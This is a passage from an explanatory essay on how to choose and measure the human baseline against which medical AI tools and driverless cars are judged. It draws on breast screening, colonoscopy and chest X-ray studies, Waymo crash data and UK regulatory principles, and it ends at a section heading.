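*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women. Under its AI strategy, scans that the AI rated low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. Every scan also had the standard two readings without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women. The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading.

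OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 scans without a radiologist reading them. Of these, 11 contained cancers that the standard readers found, or about one in 1,800. Radiologists reading the other scans with the AI's help missed another 13 cancers that the standard readers caught, but they also found 54 that the standard readers missed, far more than the 11 missed in the unread scans.

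The AI strategy recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% compared with 4.8%, and failed the trial's non-inferiority test on this measure. It recalled nobody whose scan the AI had cleared, so all its recalls came from the deferred scans, where the radiologists called back about one woman in seven. Those scans contained more cancer than usual and came with AI markings, either of which could have made the radiologists more suspicious.

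The paired design has a serious gap because its counts leave out cancers that both strategies missed. The researchers also couldn't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman had the benefit of both readings. A trial that combined Spain's unread scans with Sweden's random assignment and two-year follow-up would show whether leaving scans unread changes the interval cancer rate, which neither study establishes.

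### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence", because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. If each has its own part of the job, the radiologist no longer has to decide which to trust in every case.

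They propose several ways to do this. The AI could go first, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist could go first and leave the AI to write the report. Or the hospital could divide up whole cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and the two sharing the rest. A hospital might also switch between these arrangements, with the AI going first on chest X-rays overnight and the radiologist going first when there are trainees to teach.

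Rajpurkar and Topol's argument for separation fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better of the two. But separation also removes the chance for the human and the AI to catch each other's mistakes, and MASAI had good results with the AI and the radiologists looking at the same scans. Rajpurkar and Topol were writing an editorial, not reporting a trial, and they call for pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and what happens to patients.

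Jia and colleagues make a similar proposal, which they call autonomous decision support, and say more about how to allocate cases. They criticise systems that decide whether to defer to a person based only on the AI's confidence. For example, a bowel biopsy can show anything from a trivial change to cancer, and they want a pathologist involved in the most serious diagnoses even when the AI is confident. They would also consider the patient's history and the kinds of case that the AI or people are known to get wrong.

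Some of those criteria are easier to apply than others. Studies of one prostate cancer tool found that it performed poorly on foamy gland carcinoma and on tumours in men who had received hormone therapy. A hospital can send all the hormone therapy cases to a pathologist, because the treatment is in the patients' records. It can't do the same for foamy gland carcinoma, because nobody knows a patient has it until it has been diagnosed.

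A worked example is COBIx, an AI tool that sorts bowel biopsies into one normal and four abnormal categories. A quality check first sends a pathologist any slides that are out of focus, folded or from the wrong part of the gut. The AI may then report some normal biopsies without a pathologist. Bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, and 30–40% of them are normal, so even if the AI reported every normal one, pathologists would have only 3–4% fewer samples to report.

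For shared cases, Jia and colleagues suggest that the AI could show the clinician only its confident abnormal findings. This would draw attention to disease without overwhelming the clinician with reassuring results. But the clinician would get no AI output on anything else, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study undertreated the conditions for which the AI gave no output. A hospital that adopts this design would need to check how often its pathologists miss disease in cases where the AI shows them nothing.

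## Which humans should the AI be compared with?

Someone has to choose which human results an AI must match, whether it decides every case or defers some. The same tool can pass when compared with one group of clinicians and fail when compared with another.

Suppose a hypothetical tool checks skin lesions and misses 7 of every 100 cancers, and that it raises about as many false alarms as a doctor does. To keep the example simple, only missed cancers count as errors, so the tool's error rate is 7%. A hospital could compare it with at least six alternatives:

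| Comparator | Cancers missed per 100 | Does the 7% tool do better? |
|---|---|---|
| The best specialist | 4 | No |
| The average qualified dermatologist | 8 | Yes |
| The junior doctor who would have seen the patient | 10 | Yes |
| The present pathway, where a second doctor reviews every discharge | 5 | No |
| The junior doctor with an AI adviser | 6 | No |
| No timely care | Depends on the wait | Usually |

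In a hypothetical hospital, a junior doctor misses 10% of cancers and a second doctor catches half of those, so together they miss 5%. A company whose tool misses 7% could truthfully advertise that the tool misses 30% fewer cancers than the junior doctor alone. But if the hospital replaced both doctors with the tool, it would miss 40% more cancers than before.

### The case for and against each comparator

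The best specialist shows how much accuracy is achievable, but is the right comparator only for the few patients who would otherwise see that specialist. A hospital that rejected the tool because a national expert does better would leave its patients with the junior doctor, who does worse than the tool. The best specialist is also hard to identify. If 50 dermatologists all had a true miss rate of 8% and each assessed 100 cancers, the top scorer would typically miss only two or three, through luck. A tool required to match that score would have to be more accurate than any of the 50 dermatologists really is.

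The average qualified practitioner is easier to measure, and many hospitals can use the same figure. But the average doctor's error rate can differ from the one the average patient faces. Suppose one dermatologist sees 800 patients a year and misses 10% of cancers, while another sees 200 and misses 4%. The average of their miss rates is 7%, the same as the tool's. But together they miss 8.8% of the cancers, because the weaker doctor sees most of the patients. The average dermatologist's error rate is also irrelevant to a patient whom a nurse or a GP would otherwise have assessed.

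Comparing the tool with the clinician who would actually have seen the patient avoids these problems. The main objection is that this comparison rewards bad care, since the test gets easier as a hospital's doctors get worse. A hospital could then permanently adopt a tool when it needed better training or another doctor. It can guard against this by also comparing the tool with whatever else the same money would buy. In the example, a second doctor does more good than the tool.

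One clinician may be only part of what protects a patient, so the MASAI trial compared its AI-supported workflow with the usual two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the AI-supported workflow detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44% less reading work. Showing that it beat a single radiologist would have been much less useful to the Swedish programme. However, results from comparing whole pathways don't transfer easily. A country where one radiologist reads each scan has a different baseline, so it can't assume it would save the same amount of work.

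Where AI is already part of normal practice, clinicians who use it are the obvious comparator, because a new tool shouldn't get credit for an improvement that patients already have. But AI products change quickly, so the comparison may be out of date by the time a trial ends. It could also hide a decline if clinicians using the older AI were doing worse than they did before they had it.

For many patients, the real alternative to an AI tool is no timely care, and ignoring that baseline can deny them a useful tool. It is also the easiest baseline to abuse, because almost any tool looks good compared with nothing. A health service can shorten its waits for specialists, but it has less reason to do so if it judges every tool against those waits.

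### How the role fixes the choice

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool has to compare the care its patients would get with the tool to the care the same patients would get without it. The tool's role determines who provides the care in each case.

If the tool advises a dermatologist, the comparison is between dermatologists with the tool and similar dermatologists without it. This comparison doesn't include the tool's own 7% error rate, so a tool less accurate than the dermatologist could still pass.

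Two colonoscopy trials suggest that "similar" clinicians need to have similar experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps, some of which could become cancer. Both trials tested GI Genius, an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and counted doctors as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 examinations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found that only inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI. The share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% without the AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

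The Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, had the opposite result. Experts found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 59.9% of examinations with the AI and 47.3% without it. Non-experts had no significant gain. The two trials included different patients and counted different kinds of polyp, and the lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that a group gained nothing. Even so, a hospital staffed by experts would expect a large benefit from the AI if it relied on the Danish trial, but none if it relied on the other.

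A tool that acts alone should be compared with the care it replaces. If the hospital in the opening example wants to replace both doctors, the tool has to match the pair's 5%, and it doesn't. If the hospital only wants the tool to replace the second doctor in checking the junior doctor's discharges, it should compare the junior doctor working with the tool to the junior doctor working with a colleague. To match the colleague, the tool has to catch at least half of the cancers that the junior doctor misses, and its overall error rate doesn't show whether it does.

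A partly automated tool replaces people only on the cases it settles, and those cases tend to be easy for people too. Suppose a tool settles 600 of every 1,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, counting mistakes of every kind, while dermatologists have an error rate of 5% across all 1,000:

| Cases | Dermatologists' errors | Tool's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that the tool settles | 3 (0.5%) | 6 (1%) |
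| 400 that it defers | 47 (11.8%) | None; a dermatologist decides |
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | |

On the 600 cases where the tool would replace the dermatologists, it makes twice as many errors as they do. It looks better than them if the hospital compares its 1% error rate on those cases with their 5% rate on all cases. Adopting it would raise the total from 50 errors to 53, unless the dermatologists used the time they saved to avoid at least three of their 47 errors on the cases the tool defers to them.

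To compare the AI with humans, researchers need people to judge the cases the AI would decide alone. The Spanish breast screening trial had these judgments because radiologists also read every scan the AI had cleared. In ordinary use nobody would read those scans, so a hospital has to collect the human results before it lets the AI act alone.

A national regulator can't compare an AI tool with the care each clinic's future patients would otherwise get, because it doesn't know what that care would be. It can instead require a fixed minimum level of performance, as the FDA did for the first autonomous eye test, but this leaves each clinic to check whether the tool improves on the care it already provides.

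### A clinic with no specialist

The rule is hardest to accept where the tool is worse than a specialist but better than what patients have now. Suppose a rural clinic's nearest dermatologist has a nine-month waiting list. Of every 100 patients with skin cancer, 25 get seriously worse during the wait, and the dermatologist then misses the cancer in two of the other 75. Patients the tool flags would go straight to a surgeon for a biopsy. A prompt appointment with a dermatologist would be better still, but the clinic can't offer one.

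| Arrangement | Cancers not caught in time, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Dermatologist, no wait | 3 |
| Dermatologist after nine months (present care) | 27 |
| Tool; patients it clears go home | 7 |
| Tool; patients it clears keep their place in the queue | 2 to 4 |
| Remote dermatologist, reviewing photographs within days | 5 |

Under the rule, the clinic should compare the tool with the nine-month wait, and the tool is much better. A dermatologist would miss fewer cancers, but nobody in the area receives that standard of care, and rejecting the tool for falling short of it would mean 20 more cancers caught too late.

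But most of the 7 patients whom the tool falsely reassures and sends home would otherwise have stayed in the queue, and as many as 5 would have had their cancer diagnosed in time. They therefore aren't simply among the 27 who do badly now. The tool helps many more people than it harms, but those it harms can fairly complain that they were better off waiting.

The clinic can avoid most of this harm by using the tool to speed up care for the patients it flags and leaving everyone else in the queue. The clinic then misses only two to four cancers, depending on whether the dermatologist tends to miss the same ones as the tool. So even when a long wait is a strong reason to use the tool, it may be only a weak reason to let it discharge patients.

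If the clinic could afford the remote dermatologist, "no specialist" would no longer describe the alternative, and a tool that sends patients home would lose to that service by 7 to 5. Beating the present wait also doesn't show that the tool would help at a city hospital where patients see a dermatologist within a week. Approval based on the rural comparison should apply only to clinics in the same position, and should lapse if a specialist arrives.

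Autonomous eye tests come close to this situation because some people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination, and others would have a more thorough one.

### The average driver and the careful driver

Companies and governments have been more explicit about the human baseline for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with all the human drivers in the areas where it operates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

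Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where its cars drive. It divides the number of passenger vehicles involved in crashes by the miles such vehicles drove, excluding freeways. It raises the result to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Both the human rate and Waymo's own rate include crashes that were someone else's fault.

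This matching by place has a large effect. After the adjustment, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's San Francisco cars therefore have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, but only 66% fewer than Phoenix drivers. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't match by time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

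An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, supports the main finding. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. On that broader measure, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small. The evidence is therefore stronger that Waymo prevents injuries than that it prevents every kind of crash equally well.

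All of these human rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, mainly because researchers can't take them out. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

If those numbers were available, the calculation would be simple:

Attentive drivers' crash rate = average rate × (1 − impaired drivers' share of crashes) ÷ (1 − their share of miles)

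Suppose impaired drivers, meaning anyone drunk, tired or distracted, account for 40% of the vehicles in injury crashes but 10% of miles driven. The attentive drivers' crash rate is then two-thirds of the average (0.60 ÷ 0.90). A driverless car with 20% fewer crashes than the average driver would have 20% more than an attentive one.

After this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 73% lower than that of attentive drivers, who would have about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles with the same invented shares. Attentive drivers would match Waymo's rate only if impaired drivers accounted for about 84% of the vehicles in injury crashes while driving only 10% of the miles. That seems implausible, partly because attentive drivers are often in crashes that someone else caused.

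Whether it is fair to include drunk drivers in the human baseline depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers estimating how many injuries driverless cars prevent should include drunk drivers, because they are part of the traffic that the cars replace. But the average for all drivers is the right baseline only if the cars replace a typical mix of journeys. A ride home from a bar may replace a trip by a drunk driver, while a ride to the airport may replace one by a sober professional driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers but knows of no public data for doing so.

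Comparing a driverless taxi with the average human driver overstates its safety benefit for a sober, careful person who could drive instead. The average is also a weak basis for licensing a driverless car. It includes people who drive drunk, which the law forbids, so being safer than average shouldn't be enough to qualify.

Waymo uses a stricter baseline in some tests of how well its software avoids collisions, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This model can't provide a crash rate for the road, because real drivers move in and out of that state and nobody records the miles they drive in it. Another demanding comparison uses insurance claims. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer vehicles, so vehicle age explains little of its advantage.

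Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as an existing legal benchmark for human driving. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also put forward two alternatives: being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver.

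The Department for Transport published the draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). They set the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers, which the department considers higher than average because the average includes drivers who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. Human data used in a comparison should come from similar places. It should also sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", a group whose crash rate Waymo can't calculate.

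The department would judge whether a vehicle behaves like a careful driver, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It doesn't propose a numerical target, because it expects too few driverless miles in Britain to support one for some time and sees no easy way to choose the benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful driver, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

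A car can be judged on its behaviour before it has driven millions of miles. But it could behave well in every test and still crash too often in situations that nobody thought to test. The Act's second aim offers some protection, because the government must monitor the vehicles on the road and publish a report every year.

Hospitals must also choose which humans to compare an AI with. A radiologist who reads scans in a quiet room for a study is like the attentive driver, while a radiologist at the end of a night shift is part of the average. If an AI would take over the night shift, the hospital should compare it with the tired radiologist to estimate its effect on patients. But the hospital should also ask whether a better shift schedule would help more.

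### When the baseline moves

A human baseline can go out of date. In the opening example, an AI adviser cuts the junior doctor's miss rate from 10% to 6%. Once every junior doctor has the adviser, replacing them with the tool that has a 7% miss rate would make care worse. A trial that barred its control group from using AI would still show the tool to be better, because it would compare the tool with how doctors worked before they had the adviser.

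Clinicians may also get worse without AI once they are used to having it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that marks polyps in late 2021, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma:

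| Period | AI in use? | Examinations that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 25.3% |

The AI looks helpful compared with the same doctors' unaided work in the same months, but harmful compared with their work before it arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant. The fall in the doctors' unaided detection rate, from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4% afterwards, is significant.

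Budzyń and colleagues argue that this could undermine some randomised trials that favour AI. If doctors in a trial use AI for half of their patients and become worse at working without it, the control group no longer represents normal care and the AI's benefit looks too large. A trial whose control patients were treated by doctors who had never used AI wouldn't have this problem.

The study can't show that the AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the second period, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The doctors also found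 as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

The 13 doctors in the Norwegian trial worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last. Among the experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

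Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skills might therefore slip while AI is available and recover once it is gone. But the Norwegian results don't rule out lasting harm. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have been as much as 24% lower after the AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors had an average of about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

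Doctors may recover their unaided skill after an AI is removed, so a hospital deciding whether to keep one should compare it with how its doctors would perform some months after removal. Suppose the hospital takes the Polish results at face value. Compared with the doctors' present unaided work, the AI raises detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, which favors keeping it. But if the doctors would return to 28.4% after the AI was removed, keeping it means finding fewer adenomas. A trial that switches the AI on and off from day to day can't measure how doctors would perform months after its removal.

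In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. For example, doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The loss becomes dangerous if doctors can't cope when the AI is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

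Those periods would also keep the human baseline measurable. If an AI takes over a task completely, clinicians stop doing it, and after a few years the hospital can compare a new version only with old records or with people who are out of practice. A tool with a 7% error rate might fail against clinicians whose error rate is 6% today, then pass without improving once the same clinicians' rate has risen to 9%. A hospital that plans to automate a task should therefore measure its clinicians' performance before the AI is introduced and keep the result as one comparator for later versions.

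## How is the human error rate measured?

To measure how often its dermatologists are wrong, a hospital has to check their diagnoses against something, and often all it has is another doctor's opinion. If one dermatologist calls a mole harmless and another calls it a melanoma, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The measured error rate depends on whose answer the hospital treats as correct and on the conditions in which the dermatologists worked.

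The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Under the guidance, researchers who compare a test with anything weaker should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the terms differ so that readers know the comparator may be wrong.

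### From biopsy to the original report

Studies of medical AI use reference standards of very different strength:

| Reference standard | Advantage | How it can distort the human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or later outcome | Doesn't rest on another reading of the same image | Patients whom the doctor cleared rarely get one, so misses go uncounted |
| Expert panel | Can judge every case, including the cleared ones | Members can share a mistake, and a different panel might disagree |
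| Single expert | Cheap and quick | One person's habits and mistakes become the truth |
| Original report | Already in the records | The doctor who wrote it can't be wrong |

Biopsy is the strongest of these for skin cancer, but doctors mostly biopsy the lesions that worry them. Suppose a dermatologist sees 1,000 patients, flags 45 of the 50 who have cancer and clears the other five. If the hospital biopsies only the flagged lesions, its records contain 45 cancers, all detected, and the dermatologist's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. If one of the five missed patients returns with an obvious melanoma before the study ends, the measured sensitivity drops only to 98%.

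This gap can also count against an AI. If the AI flags a melanoma that the dermatologist cleared, and nobody takes a biopsy, the study either leaves the case out or records a false alarm.

The FDA's guidance suggests applying the reference standard to a random sample of the remaining patients and adjusting the results. If the hospital fully examined one in five of the patients whom the dermatologist cleared, it would find one of the five missed cancers on average, and could count each one it found as five. But the sample would have about a one in three chance of containing none of them. Following every cleared patient for a year or two avoids the sampling problem, though a cancer that appears later may not have been present at the first visit.

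Even a biopsy diagnosis depends on a pathologist's opinion. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites research in which breast pathologists often disagreed with a consensus diagnosis, and a study in which an AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on the reference panel. It also notes that when a test and an imperfect reference share errors, the test can look better or worse than it is.

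Labels from a panel and labels from a single expert cause different problems. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses the example of bone marrow cells, some of which are borderline between two types. A majority vote gives a borderline cell a definite label and erases the doubt. A model trained on one expert's labels learns to draw the line where that expert does. If the same expert also labels the test set, the model has an advantage over a doctor who draws the line slightly differently, even if the doctor's line is just as defensible.

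The original report is the weakest reference for measuring human error, because treating it as correct makes the human error rate zero by definition. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, says that the clinicians who decide the correct answer shouldn't be those being tested. They also shouldn't base their decision on the AI's output, since that would tend to make the reference agree with the AI. The Danish chest X-ray studies met the first condition by having separate radiologists judge the films, so the original reports could be counted as wrong.

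### Why agreement can't rank the AI and the doctor

A hospital might try to avoid the problem by measuring concordance, which is how often the AI and the doctor reach the same decision. Suppose the AI's error rate is *a*, the doctor's is *h*, and their errors are independent. On a yes/no question, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + *ah*

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor in 10%, they agree in 88.4% (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10). They agree equally often if the error rates are swapped, or if each is wrong in about 6.2% of cases. A hospital that knows only the agreement rate can't tell whether the AI makes one-fifth as many errors as its doctors or five times as many.

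Agreement rates can also make observers seem less accurate than they are. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on computer vision, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree only 90.5% of the time.

Errors are often not independent, because a blurred photograph or an unusual melanoma can mislead both the AI and the doctor. If *s* is the share of cases that both get wrong, the formula becomes:

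Agreement = 1 − *a* − *h* + 2*s*

Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and they agree in 82%. If they are wrong on exactly the same cases, they always agree, and one patient in ten gets a wrong answer that neither would question.

Very high concordance with a fallible doctor can therefore be a bad sign. If a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect AI would agree with that doctor in only 90%. An AI that agrees in 95% must share the doctor's mistake in at least 5% of cases. A hospital that required 95% concordance would reject the perfect AI.

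Researchers can measure how far errors overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a measure called error consistency, which corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance:

Error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the AI and the doctor are each wrong in 10% of cases and agree in 90%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.82 and their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A score of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means that they are wrong in the same cases. Calculating the expected agreement requires both error rates, so it needs a reference standard too.

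Another shortcut is to apply the reference standard only where the AI and the doctor disagree, which the FDA calls discrepant resolution. With independent error rates of 2% and 10%, 1,000 cases would divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 882 | 98 |
| AI wrong | 18 | 2 |

Testing the 116 disagreements perfectly would show that the AI made 80 fewer errors than the doctor. It wouldn't show the error rate of either, because nobody has checked the 884 agreements. If both were wrong in 50 of those instead of two, the AI's error rate would be 6.8% and the doctor's 14.8%. In its 2007 guidance, the FDA therefore says that researchers must also check at least some of the agreements. It also says that using a third doctor rather than a proper reference standard to settle the disagreements provides little or no usable information about accuracy.

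### How disagreement between experts limits accuracy

When a panel decides the correct answer, its disagreements limit how accurate any individual expert can appear. If three of five radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, the majority verdict is pneumonia. An equally skilled sixth radiologist has only about a 60% chance of matching that verdict.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. An expert's expected accuracy is the share of the panel that supports the majority answer, averaged across cases. Suppose a five-person panel is unanimous on 60 of 100 films, splits four to one on 25 and splits three to two on 15. The expected accuracy is (60 × 1) + (25 × 0.8) + (15 × 0.6), or 89 films out of 100. A radiologist as good as the panel's members would therefore have a measured error rate of 11%.

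Elangovan and colleagues tested the rule on 500 chest X-rays for which a panel of five radiologists had set the reference answer and three other radiologists had given their own readings. The three matched the panel's answer about 95% of the time when the panel was nearly unanimous, but 63% of the time, not much better than a coin toss, when it split three to two.

A different panel could easily have reversed a close verdict. If 60% of all radiologists would call a film abnormal, most members of a new panel of five would call it normal about 32% of the time.

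Disputed cases can also hide real differences between AI and experts. One task was to detect medical devices, such as tubes, on the films. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Where the panel agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98 and two AI models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the panel split three to two, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76. Newer models may do better, but an overall average could hide the same kind of gap. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

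The rule doesn't cap an AI's score in the same way. An AI that learned to predict what most radiologists would say could match the panel more often than any one radiologist does, without being better at finding disease. Leaving out the disputed cases wouldn't solve this. The FDA warns that removing difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

### The same students, marked twice

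A crossover study from Hungary shows how much the choice of reference standard can matter. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once with an AI and once without, at least 28 days apart, and the order of the two sessions was random. In the AI session, students answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 70% of them, according to the labels in the public collection they came from.

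The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the same X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's answers. On the usual scale, 0 means no osteoarthritis, 1 means doubtful, and 2 to 4 mean increasingly severe disease. The original labels had put 25 knees at 0 and 25 at 2 or above. The panel graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful and moved five from healthy to diseased. The main analysis left out the doubtful knees:

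| Reference standard | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Change in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | +23% (95% interval +8% to +40%) |
| Panel, 27 images | 78.4% | 80.8% | +16% (−7% to +45%) |

The students' unaided error rate is 39.6% by one standard and 21.6% by the other, although the answers come from the same session. The lower rate is only slightly better than the 22.2% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, because 21 of the 27 remaining knees were diseased.

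The AI's benefit shrank mainly because the researchers scored only the 27 clear images and left out the 23 doubtful ones, which had produced most of the benefit. The gain on the clear images was also small under the original labels, and could have been due to chance. On the doubtful images, seeing the AI's answer turned 116 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones, judged by the original labels. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so the students may have learned from it that collection's cutoff for labelling the disease rather than how to recognise the disease.

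The AI's estimated benefit also depended on how the researchers labelled the doubtful knees. When they kept all 50 images, the AI raised the odds of a right answer by 1.5% if they counted those knees as healthy and by 11% if they counted them as diseased. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Whether the doubtful knees were counted as healthy or diseased also changed the kind of mistake the students seemed to be making, so a hospital could draw opposite conclusions about automation bias from the same answers. With those knees counted as healthy, students followed a wrong AI answer 354 times, and 247 of those errors were false alarms. With them counted as diseased, students did so 533 times, and all of those errors were missed disease.

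The study doesn't show that the panel was right and the original labels wrong. Before they discussed the images, the three panel members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more than chance, and their grades were more severe on average than the original labels. The participants were also teenagers working with a deliberately mediocre AI, so the effect may differ in size for clinicians.

### How the test changes the people who take it

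Even with a good reference standard, a test can give a misleading human error rate if it is unlike ordinary work. Radiologists normally know why a patient has come in and can look at earlier scans. In RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, Louis Plesner, who led the Danish studies, says that many earlier studies claiming AI was superior gave radiologists only the image.

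His own 2023 comparison used 2,040 consecutive X-rays from four hospitals. When radiologists reported a collapsed lung, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 56–86% for four commercial AI tools. The study didn't measure how much of that advantage came from knowing the patient's history. Withholding the history is reasonable for comparing how well people and software read an image, but not for predicting what will happen to patients when software replaces the radiologist.

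Studies that compare language models with physicians on written cases have a similar problem, because they can't measure the error rate of a real consultation. They can still measure how well each side reasons from the same facts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, an opinion article, therefore goes too far in calling such studies scientifically invalid. It argues that text-only cases handicap physicians, who normally examine the patient themselves, but a written case may even help them, because another clinician has already decided which facts to include.

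Researchers often include extra patients with disease in a test so that they need fewer cases overall. This shifts the predictive values, and the FDA's 2022 guidance warns that readers may also notice how common disease is in the test and change how they read. Using unusually difficult cases can also make human error look more common than it is in the clinic.

According to the same guidance, people may read differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer. They could be less careful, or do better than usual because they are rested and have no queue. The direction of the error is hard to predict, so a study can't simply correct for it afterwards.

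Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much viewing conditions affect ordinary people's accuracy in answering questions about everyday images. Participants saw images from a set of 960, either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%, and on one set of images the gap was 24 percentage points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had a glimpse of the image and saw the question afterwards, but only six beat those who saw the question first and had unlimited time.

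Nobody reads an X-ray in 80 milliseconds, so the size of that gap doesn't carry over to medicine. A more relevant finding comes from a test that involves finding small details in large pictures. The published human accuracy was about 99%, but participants in this study never averaged more than 61%. They saw the pictures at a fixed size, and the details may have been too small to make out. A radiologist who reads a reduced copy of a scan on a laptop could have the same difficulty.

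### Who the comparison groups have been

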